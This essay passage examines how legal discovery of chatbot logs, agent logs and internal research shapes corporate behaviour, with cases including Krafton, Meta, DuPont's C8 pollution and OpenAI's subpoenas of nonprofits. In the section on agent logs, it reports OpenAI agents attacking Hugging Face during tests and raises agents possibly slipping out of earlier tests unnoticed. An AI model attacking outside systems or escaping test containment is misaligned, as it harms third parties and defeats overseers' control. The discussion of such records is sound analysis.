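*Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* shows how revealing such an exchange can be. Krafton, a South Korean game company, bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. It also agreed to leave the studio's leaders in charge unless it had cause to dismiss them. In 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that a sequel would trigger a large payment, and the company's chief executive then asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying.

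The chatbot produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", with steps for taking control of the studio's publishing account and preparing a legal defense. Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, says the chief executive followed most of it. On July 1, 2025, Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders, saying the game was not ready. The chief executive later admitted deleting the ChatGPT logs, but Krafton had to hand over a surviving copy of the strategy in discovery.

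In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the stated reason was a pretext. It reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment by 258 days. The strategy was strong evidence of intent because it set out the aim before Krafton acted, and Krafton's later conduct matched it. A question to a chatbot would prove much less on its own, because people also ask about things they don't intend to do.

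Users do not control every copy of what they type. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give plaintiffs in a copyright lawsuit 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The users who had those conversations were not parties to the lawsuit.

### AI meeting notes and agent logs

AI notetakers, which join calls, transcribe them and write summaries, make it riskier to rely on talking to avoid a record. If a manager says in a launch meeting that the test results are poor but the date cannot move, lawyers can use the transcript instead of depending on what others remember. Employees who know this may become as guarded in meetings as they are in email, as the FOMC's newer members did.

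The notes can also be wrong. A summary may turn one person's passing doubt into something the whole group agreed on, and busy participants may never correct it. The original recording would show what was said, but a company may have deleted it and kept only the summary, which could leave both sides arguing over a sentence nobody in the meeting said.

Van Ness Feldman advises companies to extend legal holds to chatbot histories, relevant prompts and auto-delete settings. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) warns that traditional holds miss data that software generates by itself. An ordinary hold relies on employees to save their messages, but an engineer may not know a log exists or be able to stop a server from deleting it.

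This matters most for AI agents, which can produce long logs of their commands and reasoning text without a person writing anything. Training engineers to avoid words like "dangerous" does not change the record of which commands an agent ran. The logs are therefore likely to be a fuller record of what happened than employees' messages, although they do not show what anyone at the company knew unless someone read them.

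The company still decides how long to keep the logs. Its safety staff need old logs to find out when an agent first began to misbehave, but its lawyers may worry that a plaintiff could one day search millions of pages of them. When OpenAI learned in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during tests, it almost certainly expected a lawsuit, so it had to keep the logs of those tests. It had no such clear duty to keep logs from earlier tests that seemed to have gone normally, unless some other case or law required it. If agents had already slipped out of one of those earlier tests unnoticed, its logs might be the only evidence.

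## Does fear of disclosure make companies study risks less?

A company that worries about how a safety study would look in court can decide not to run it. It then has no results to delete or withhold. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law makes this the rational choice for many manufacturers.

### How ignorance can pay

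Wagner wrote about products whose harm appears years later, such as a chemical that causes cancer. Someone who sues over such a chemical must prove that it probably caused her illness, and courts expect scientific research showing that it can. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, because it knows what is in the product (often a trade secret) and hears customers' complaints. When Wagner wrote, the federal government's testing program took six to eight years to study one substance. So if the manufacturer does no research, many victims never have a case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

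A manufacturer that does test faces what she calls a "penalty for knowledge", because a bad result gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Some states excuse a company for dangers that the best testing of the time could not have found, but others do not, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. Even in states that allow this defense, a company loses it if a jury decides that its testing fell slightly short, and the plaintiffs can still use its results against it.

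Suppose a solvent has been on sale for ten years, and its maker thinks there is a 10% chance that it causes cancer. If it does, it has already done $2 billion of harm and will do another $2 billion over the next ten years. Without a study, victims have a 5% chance of proving their case, so the company expects to pay $20 million (10% × 5% × $4 billion).

A $5 million study would settle the question. If the result was bad, the company would stop selling the solvent, but its past victims would have a 70% chance of winning. The company would expect to pay them $140 million (10% × 70% × $2 billion), on top of the cost of the study. The study would prevent $200 million of expected harm to the public, but the company would be $125 million better off without it.

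Most of that $125 million comes from the ten years of past sales. Before the launch, the company would have had no victims to compensate and could have changed the formula cheaply. Companies are therefore most tempted to avoid studying a product's risks when it is already in wide use.

Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. This fits her theory but does not prove it, because manufacturers might have tested little even without fear of lawsuits. Testing costs money, the market seldom rewards it, and regulators often failed to demand it. Wagner herself attributes the lack of testing only partly to liability law.

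She also limits the argument to delayed harm. A family whose battery catches fire can often prove the cause from the wreckage, so the battery company would gain much less by skipping its heat test.

### Why a duty to test is not enough

A plaintiff can answer that the company had a duty to test, which *Borel*, the asbestos case, recognized. She can also argue that the company should have known of the danger, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. But both arguments concern the company's conduct, and she must separately prove that the product caused her injury. She may also have to show that a proper test would have revealed the danger, and the only good evidence of that may be the study nobody ran. As Wagner points out, a manufacturer can then escape liability because it failed to test.

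Courts are harder on a company that runs a study and destroys it than on one that never runs it. Wagner notes that some courts respond to destroyed evidence by making the defendant disprove negligence and causation. The rules on spoliation (the destruction of evidence) do not apply to a company that never ran the study, even though the plaintiff lacks the same information.

Avoiding research into a product's risks protects a company only until somebody else does the research. Doctors had been studying asbestos workers for decades before *Borel*, and independent scientists linked smoking to cancer regardless of what the tobacco companies chose to investigate. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money on discrediting public research that suggests they are doing harm. Wagner extends the argument about avoiding research to regulation, where a company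 that looks for a danger and finds one may face stricter rules than a company that never looked.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes making companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's proposed "knowledge remedy", in which a court would make a defendant pay for the missing research.

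### Do jurors punish a company for weighing costs against lives?

Once engineers know about a danger, they may calculate whether fixing it is worth the money, and that calculation can also hurt the company in court. The economist W. Kip Viscusi worried that jurors punish companies for making the calculation, however well they do it. His paper *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) begins with real verdicts. In one, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle.

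General Motors (GM) had a similar problem with a 1973 memo by the engineer Edward Ivey. Ivey valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing every fuel fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car to GM. He added that it was impossible to put a value on human life. A Georgia jury heard about this analysis in a case over a burned truck driver and awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Viscusi cites interviews in which the jurors kept repeating "they knew". In 1999 the memo helped persuade a Los Angeles jury to award $4.8 billion.

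Appeals courts later threw out the Chrysler and Georgia awards, and the trial judge cut the Los Angeles award to about $1.1 billion. But the original amounts may still frighten a company deciding whether to commission an analysis.

Viscusi gave 489 jury-eligible people different versions of an invented case to isolate the effect of the analysis. In the main versions, a carmaker had decided against changing an electrical system, which would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the mock jurors had to decide whether to add punitive damages. A later experiment with 206 people tested two more versions.

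| What the company had done | Jurors who favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $3 million, as the car safety regulator then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
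| Analysis, with an explanation that similar ones had led to safer cars | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to go well above it to change the company's behavior. Explaining the purpose of the analysis brought the median penalty back to the level expected with no analysis.

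Robert MacCoun, who studies how juries decide, replied in the same issue with *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He writes that the finding should surprise nobody after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. If he is right, some of the mock jurors may have been reacting to the popular story about Ford's memo, much of which is wrong.

The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that companies are legally safer if they don't study risks. Even when the company had done no analysis, 85% of the jurors wanted to punish it, so skipping the analysis reduced the penalty but did not usually prevent one. That company had thought there might be some risk, though not a significant one, so the experiment did not test a company that was unaware of the danger. Viscusi's participants also answered alone, without hearing from a defense lawyer, and no judge could reduce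 their awards.

Some of their disapproval was also reasonable. The fix cost $4 million for each life saved, which was too expensive if a life was worth $3 million. By 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million, which would have justified the same fix. A juror who thought the company had set the value of life too low held a view that the regulator later adopted.

Viscusi believes that such verdicts taught GM to stop doing these analyses. His evidence is that the 315-page report on GM's faulty ignition switch mentions none. But GM's engineers had decided early on that stalling was not a safety problem, so they had no obvious reason to commission one. That mistake could explain the lack of an analysis as easily as fear of a jury could.

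The same reaction appeared after the March 2026 verdicts against Meta. Frances Haugen, who leaked the company's research in 2021, said Meta had weighed the pros and cons of different designs and repeatedly chosen profit over safety, according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026). If she is right, Meta deserves criticism for those choices. But a company that never compared the designs would have been harder to criticize, and its users would have been no safer.

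### What Meta stopped its researchers from studying

Meta is the best recent case because a leak, several lawsuits and testimony to Congress have all exposed how it controls research. They point to two different fears, one of leaks and one of lawsuits. Canceling a study protects a company against both, but lesser precautions may not. A company can limit who reads a study to prevent leaks, but discovery still reaches a report that only three people have opened. It may also bring lawyers into the work and hope that privilege will cover it, but that does not stop an employee from copying the file.

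Haugen's leak seems to have made Meta more cautious. In a note to employees in October 2021, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that when companies are attacked for studying their own effects, they learn that it is safer not to look. Meta then tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children. Current and former employees later gave Congress a company presentation from November 2021 that advised researchers to involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their messages, and to describe their findings less definitely. The timing suggests that the leak prompted this advice, but the advice was useful mainly against lawsuits and regulators. Meta had ended Project Mercury, its study of people who gave up Facebook, before Haugen leaked anything.

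In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company knew children were being harmed in its virtual reality products. One of them could not say what percentage of children were affected, explaining that "Meta would not allow me to conduct that research". *The Jury Is Asking About Punitive Damages. Read into that*, by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, quotes the remark.

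A researcher whose study the company refused can reliably report the refusal but may not know the reason for it. Meta called the allegations false and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That figure does not show whether any of the studies measured how many children were harmed.

The clearest evidence that companies fear legal exposure from their research comes from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter research on teenagers to limit the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege and ordered Meta to hand over the messages. Meta disagreed, saying these were routine conversations with lawyers and that nobody had deleted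 any findings.

This court finding concerns motive as well as conduct. But Williams was deciding whether the District could read the messages, which requires less proof than a final judgment that Meta committed fraud. Blocking a study also does more damage than rewording a report, because readers of the reworded report can still ask for the data.

In August 2026 a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research, because he had seen people misinterpret and misrepresent it during a famous leak, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He feared leaks and bad publicity, not lawsuits, and he did not argue against doing the research. His concern has some basis, since many people misread the leaked survey about Instagram and teenage girls' body image. But publishing the whole survey at the start would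 have made that mistake easier to correct.

Newly unredacted documents from a filing became public in late October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. It also set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" and "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health.

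In *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco*, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026) writes that Meta's researchers were frustrated because lawyers were stopping their studies of young people, and that a judge had rejected the company's claim of privilege over the correspondence. One researcher asked whether the legal department would approve a study with only questions about positive outcomes.

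Companies can have good reasons to restrict research on children, such as protecting their privacy or needing parents' consent, but those reasons would apply equally to a study of positive outcomes. The question therefore suggests the researcher thought the lawyers were worried about what a study might find. It doesn't show whether they were, and their replies would be better evidence.

O'Connor also describes Meta's plans to influence a review of social media and young people's mental health by the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government. Meta hoped to "greatly shape" the questions the reviewers asked. If that failed, it planned to work with another group and make sure evaluations of product features were left out.

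The plans fit Wagner's prediction that companies will try to discredit outside research as well as avoid doing their own, but they do not show that anyone carried them out. Many academics had criticized Haidt's reading of the evidence for scientific reasons, so their criticism does not show that Meta's plan worked. O'Connor is a committed critic of the industry. She and her colleagues found that at least half of the high-profile social media research they examined had ties to technology companies that the researchers should have disclosed. Many researchers did not disclose them, though a financial tie does not make a result wrong.

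These records are strong evidence that lawyers limited some of Meta's research because of what it might reveal. They do not show how much research Meta would otherwise have done. Meta continued to study young users after 2021, and plaintiffs have used some of the results in court.

### Why hospitals became more open

Hospitals provide the best evidence that lawsuits need not have this effect. Many doctors have long believed that the threat of malpractice suits, which accuse them of careless treatment, leads people to hide medical errors. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), law professor Joanna Schwartz found that neither supporters nor critics of this view had much evidence. She surveyed more than 5,000 members of a national organization of risk managers, and 413 responded. She also interviewed 35 people who handled legal risk or patient safety. The first 25 worked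 at fifteen hospitals, and she then added ten survey respondents to cover a wider range of hospitals.

They told her that hospitals had once been secretive about errors but had become more willing to discuss them with patients and staff, even though patients could still sue. Most also found lawsuits useful, because claims alerted them to errors their own reporting systems had missed and they learned more from the evidence gathered in discovery.

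Only about 8% of recipients answered the survey, and they may have cared more about patient safety than the rest. Risk managers also have an interest in describing their hospitals as open. But their account is detailed enough to suggest why hospitals might differ from a company like Meta.

The participants gave several reasons for the change. Many states had passed laws that required hospitals to tell patients about errors or that protected apologies. Hospitals had found that honesty reduced their legal costs. The law also kept many of their internal discussions of errors confidential, a protection that most companies lack for their safety research.

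The number of people affected matters too. A hospital that admits to a surgical error usually faces one claim, from a patient who may already know that something went wrong. A study showing that an app harms teenagers could help thousands of plaintiffs at once, including many who had never suspected the app, so openness is much more expensive for the app's maker. Schwartz's results are good evidence that the threat of lawsuits does not inevitably silence an organization, but they only weakly suggest that Meta's lawyers had nothing to fear.

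### Are AI companies likely to do less safety research?

AI developers publish an unusual amount of research on the dangers of their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release safety test results with their major models, and their researchers write papers on how models deceive users or evade controls. After the March 2026 verdicts, some commentators predicted that companies would reconsider such research.

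Vanian (2026) reported for CNBC, in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, that Facebook had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier, partly to show that it was serious about understanding its effects on users, and that their work had since become a legal liability. Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the company's researchers had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to. Boland left the company in 2020, so he did not see the later restrictions firsthand.

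The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that companies may be less willing to examine harm openly if their studies of it become legal liabilities. According to the article, this is especially important for AI tools, whose long-term effects on users are largely unknown. AI companies may have even more to fear than Meta did. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that they lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades.

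These are predictions, and confirming them would require records like Meta's, in which a researcher proposes a study and a lawyer refuses it because of the legal risk. The best-known messages from lawsuits against AI companies are about money, control and pirated books rather than canceled safety studies. Rosie Campbell testified in Musk's suit that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams, but this isn't evidence that legal risk was the reason. A company may also close a team to save money, to move staff to products or because its leader has quit.

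At least one example suggests the opposite. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it over his suicide, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Any plaintiff could use the number to show that OpenAI knew about the problem. But OpenAI published it alongside model changes that it said had made responses safer, so the research may also have helped its defense. A company already being sued over a danger cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of it, and may do better by showing that it investigated.

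AI developers have other reasons to keep studying risks. They need to know whether a model follows instructions before they can sell it. Many of their safety researchers joined to do this work and could leave if the company stopped it. Testing a model before release also carries less legal risk than studying a product already in use, because the company can still fix the model before anyone is hurt.

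Fear of lawsuits is therefore more likely to affect studies of what chatbots do to their existing users, such as whether months of daily conversation make lonely teenagers more isolated. As with Wagner's chemicals, the harm would build up slowly and have many possible causes, and a study that found harm could help thousands of past users sue. Outsiders can test a public model for dangerous answers without the company's help, but they could not easily do these studies themselves because only the company can see how millions of people talk to the model over time.

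## Does discovery make companies act more safely, and what does it cost?

Discovery could make companies act more safely in two ways. It can reveal a danger that somebody then fixes, and companies that expect discovery can decide not to create the danger. The evidence is much better for the first effect than for the second.

### The case for discovery as regulation

Zambrano compares discovery with an agency's subpoena power and expects it to deter misconduct by raising the chance of exposure. One of his main examples is a shareholders' suit against Disney over a $140 million payout to a departing executive. Discovery produced thousands of pages of testimony, business records and private correspondence. The court found in 2005 that Disney was not liable, but the company and several of its peers still reformed how their boards worked. Zambrano credits the documents for those reforms.

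He also cites *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, in which a former lifeguard sued over sexual harassment. Discovery showed that the city had failed to tell its employees about its harassment policy or keep track of its supervisors' conduct. After the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her in 1998, employers across the country adopted policies and training. But the ruling also gave employers a defense if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment, so even those that knew nothing about the city's records had a good reason to adopt a policy.

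Neither case concerns a dangerous product. Zambrano's closest example is an anecdote from a study of law firms, in which a lawyer defending a product liability suit learned enough to tell the company's chief executive that its safety and quality-control systems "were a mess". He also notes that airlines learn from lawsuits about some injuries, such as those from turbulence, that official accident reports miss. These examples show that companies learn from lawsuits, but it is an inference that they would not have learned the same things otherwise.

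*Litigation Discovery and Corporate Governance* (Gorga and Halberstam, 2014) argues that repeated demands for internal records led American companies to keep better records, monitor themselves more closely and make decisions more carefully. Its evidence, largely from shareholder suits such as the Disney case, shows that courts and regulators used what discovery brought out. The effect on companies' habits is harder to establish, because securities laws and stock exchange rules also changed over the same decades. Pressure from discovery can also make records worse, as Google's deleted chats show, and both effects can occur in one company if its board keeps fuller minutes while its engineers write less down.

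Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to encourage product safety, at least when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge it. There is good evidence that regulators lacked such information about chemicals. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, report that in 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered a limited amnesty to companies that had failed to disclose risks as required. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. This supports Wagner's view that companies were withholding a great deal, but it also shows that an agency can sometimes get the information without a lawsuit.

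### How the C8 papers came out

Shapira, a law professor, and Zingales, an economist, studied whether the threat of lawsuits had given the chemical company DuPont enough reason to stop polluting. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released a chemical called PFOA, or C8, from a plant in West Virginia where it made Teflon. C8 is a "forever chemical", which means it does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood.

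In the mid-1990s, the Tennants, a farming family, saw their cattle die after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Local regulators blamed the family for neglecting the animals. Through a family connection, the Tennants found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and sued DuPont.

In discovery, Bilott received tens of thousands of DuPont's documents, which mentioned C8 only once, in passing. He understood why that mention mattered because DuPont's supplier, 3M, had publicly announced that it would stop making the chemical. 3M did that only after one of its employees had reported concerns to the regulator. As with Frances Haugen's leak from Facebook, information from an insider helped lawyers work out what to look for.

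Bilott then brought a class action for people whose drinking water contained C8. DuPont had held workshops to teach employees to avoid creating a paper trail about the chemical. But the lawyer who ran them had written candid personal emails, apparently without realizing that the company's servers stored them. In one he warned that the matter was "about to hit the fan". The emails helped the plaintiffs continue their case and later win punitive damages.

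The papers showed what people at DuPont had learned, and when:

- By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and the next year DuPont's laboratory reported that C8 had killed dogs.
- In 1981, after 3M found eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats, DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers. Two had babies with similar defects. DuPont moved women out of the C8 unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbors.
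- In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and other places near the plant, and found C8 in it.

That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to consider whether to stop using C8, install an incinerator to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping. The executives decided to carry on without the incinerator, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

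Seven births are too few to prove that C8 caused the defects. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels was not a health hazard, though it left out important findings. The papers therefore do not prove that the executives knew they were making their neighbors ill, but they do show that the executives knew the water contained a toxic chemical that the body could not get rid of. DuPont also chose not to find out more. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

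The lawsuit eventually produced that study. DuPont agreed in the class-action settlement to let an independent panel of scientists investigate. Bilott's team used $70 million of the settlement to offer residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 took part. In 2012 the panel linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont stopped using the chemical the following year, 29 years after the meeting. The findings probably contributed to that decision, though the EPA was also involved by then.

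### How likely did detection have to be?

In a paper first circulated in 2017, Shapira and Zingales calculated whether the 1984 decision made financial sense for DuPont's shareholders. Their calculation is similar to the earlier example of a company deciding whether to fix a danger, but it also accounts for the delay before DuPont had to pay.

A payment that is decades away costs a company less than the same payment today, because it can invest the money in the meantime. The present value of a future payment is the amount the company would have to invest now to cover it. Shapira and Zingales assumed that money would grow at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. Applying that rate to DuPont's main payments gives these results:

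| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Class action settlement, including the health study and medical monitoring | $457 million | $64 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA for failing to disclose information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal injury suits | $671 million | $31 million |
| | Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

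Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which they value at $18.8 million in 1984.

DuPont therefore had to weigh a sure cost of $18.8 million for the incinerator against a possible penalty of $100 million. The expected penalty is $100 million multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. At a 10% chance it is $10 million, so building the incinerator would waste shareholders' money, but at 30% it is $30 million and the incinerator is worth building. The break-even probability is about 19%, so polluting was the cheaper choice if the executives thought they were less likely than that to be caught and punished.

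The public would have been better off with the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to health at $369 million in 1984 dollars, almost twenty times the incinerator's cost. They counted only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest the plant, and left out environmental damage.

Delay made a large difference. If DuPont had paid everything ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have fallen to 7.4%. Paying an extra $1 billion in 2023 would have mattered less, adding only about $26 million to the 1984 value and lowering the break-even probability to about 15%. Delay also protected the people in charge, since 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired by the time the press began to take a serious interest in 2003.

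The paper also values a $1 billion penalty in 2017 at $100 million in 1984. At the paper's interest rate, it was worth about $46 million. The $100 million total is still right, because DuPont paid much of the money in 2005.

Whether the executives really thought the chance was below 19% is less certain. Shapira and Zingales found no record of the odds they had in mind. The two authors argue that DuPont paid as much as it did only because several unlikely things happened:

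- the Tennants found a lawyer who knew the industry from the inside;
- DuPont's own lawyer left revealing emails on its servers;
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill;
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on research.

If each had a 50% chance, they point out, the chance of all four was only about 6%.

This argument probably makes detection look too unlikely. The 6% is the chance of only one route to a large penalty, and DuPont could have been caught in other ways. For example, another lawyer might have followed up 3M's announcement, or a DuPont employee might have gone to the EPA. The four events were also not fully independent, since a less capable lawyer might not have found the emails or thought of paying for the study. The result also depends partly on the high interest rates of 1984. At 5%, the same payments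 would have been worth about $300 million.

Even so, the calculation shows that a penalty of more than $1 billion may not deter a company that expects to pay it decades later. Larger penalties might not help much, because they also give a company more reason to hide what it knows. The paper instead proposes shortening the delay and rewarding employees who report pollution.

### Has anyone measured the effect on safety?

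Direct evidence is scarce. Zambrano accepts that how much discovery adds to the deterrent effect of lawsuits in general is a nearly "imponderable" question. Stancil (2018) argues in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation* that the social benefits are so hard to measure that nobody can say how much discovery would be best. His objection applies equally to those who want more discovery and those who want less. None of these scholars compares companies' accident or injury rates before and after their internal documents came out.

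The effect of exposed documents on a company's safety is hard to isolate. After the ignition-switch scandal, for example, General Motors faced a recall, a criminal case, congressional hearings and terrible publicity all at once. Researchers could compare an exposed company with its rivals, but the rivals would have seen the same news. If injuries fell by 30% at the exposed company and by 20% at its rivals, the documents might account for only the difference of 10 percentage points, or for more if they also frightened the rivals into being more careful.

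Economists have studied the effect of product liability as a whole. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) cite studies of several widely sold products and conclude that liability may do little to make many products safer. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* reviews the evidence and calls the record "mixed", finding that liability sometimes leads to new safety measures but generally achieves less than it could.

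These findings don't isolate the effect of discovery, but they give reason to doubt that it makes products much safer. Companies fear discovery largely because it helps plaintiffs win, so if the threat of liability has little effect on a product, the threat of discovery probably has little effect too. Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion is most convincing for products whose dangers customers and regulators can see. Discovery can add more when only the manufacturer knows of the danger, as Wagner argues. But victims often take longest to find out whom to sue in these cases, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest when discovery would reveal the most.

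### What discovery costs

The best-known attack on the cost of discovery is *The Centre Cannot Hold* (Beisner, 2010), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute. It cites estimates that discovery accounts for 50% to 90% of the cost of a case. In a survey of Fortune 200 companies, large cases in 2008 averaged 1,044 pages produced in discovery for every page that became an exhibit. Beisner also describes a federal housing agency that spent $6 million, about a ninth of its annual budget, answering a subpoena in a lawsuit it was not a party to.

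These figures show that discovery can be very expensive, but they are a poor guide to the typical case. The 90% applies to cases that use discovery heavily, while the average in the same estimate is 50%. Percentages also don't measure the amount spent, and half the cost of a small case may be modest. The Chamber's institute and two allied groups designed the survey behind the page count. All the figures predate the 2015 rule on proportionality and today's software for reviewing documents. Supporters of broad discovery reply that critics have never proved that the costs are excessive in general.

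The ratio of pages to exhibits is also a weak measure of waste, because lawyers use many documents to question witnesses or negotiate a settlement without showing them at trial. Nobody knows in advance which page will matter, either. The reference that led Bilott to C8 was one line in tens of thousands of documents, and a narrower search might have missed it.

Zambrano proposes comparing the cost of discovery with the cost of an agency investigation into the same conduct. This is fairer than comparing it only with the money at stake in one lawsuit, because exposing a danger may benefit people outside the case, but it is harder to apply to product injuries. In a Jotwell review, law professor Robin Effron admired Zambrano's article but asked whether a general theory of discovery could rest so heavily on statutes that Congress wanted private plaintiffs to enforce.

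Another problem, according to Stancil, is that plaintiffs decide what to ask for with their own interests in mind. A plaintiff may demand too much to pressure the company, or give up a search that would have helped the public because the company has offered enough money.

**Settling to avoid the expense.** Beisner cites a survey of trial lawyers from both sides in which 71% said that litigants use discovery to force settlements. Suppose a plaintiff has a 5% chance of winning $2 million, so the claim is worth $100,000. If discovery would cost the company $600,000, fighting the case would cost it $700,000 on average. It would save money by settling for $500,000, five times what the claim is worth. A company with a safe product would face the same choice, so settlements like this give companies no reason to make products safer.

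Defendants can use expense against plaintiffs too. The tobacco companies won for decades partly by making smokers' lawyers spend all their money. High costs therefore lead defendants to pay some weak claims and plaintiffs to abandon some strong ones.

Fear of a damaging document can also lead companies to spend money on safety measures that do little good. The railway engineer who blamed an email for louder train horns made a similar complaint about positive train control, which can stop a train automatically. Congress required that system after a deadly collision in California in 2008, so fear of lawsuits was not the main reason for it. The engineer said the industry spent about $1 billion on it to save perhaps one life a year. Over 30 years that would be about $33 million per life, well above the $9.1 million at which the EPA valued a life in 2009.

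Excessive caution may do more harm when it keeps useful products off the market. The Cato Institute review finds that liability is especially burdensome for new products with uncertain risks. Polinsky and Shavell add that liability can raise prices enough that people stop buying products that would have benefited them. Both concerns are about liability in general, and nobody has shown how much of the problem comes from discovery.

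### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also use discovery against people trying to hold them to account. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it but were not parties to the case, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

One was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in August a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted information about any links between Encode and Musk, as well as Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill that would require AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.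 Encode was campaigning for the bill, which became law that September.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a similar demand at home in Oklahoma. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

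OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to find out whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and, Kwon said, had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit and said that using a sheriff to deliver them was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

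Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI that year, so the company had grounds to wonder who was helping him. But it doesn't explain the request about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Calvin believes the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. The breadth of the requests is consistent with that, though lawyers often ask for more than they need, and no court has found that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

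Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. Calvin said OpenAI had not responded by October 10. A lawyer who worked for free saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* in The Verge. Although OpenAI would hardly notice that sum, it is a lot of money for a group with three employees.

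The greater harm may be to the groups' sources. An OpenAI employee who wants to warn a watchdog about a danger has to consider whether the company could later use a subpoena to learn what was said. The employee cannot know in advance whether a judge would reject the request.

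## What keeps internal documents from being found or published?

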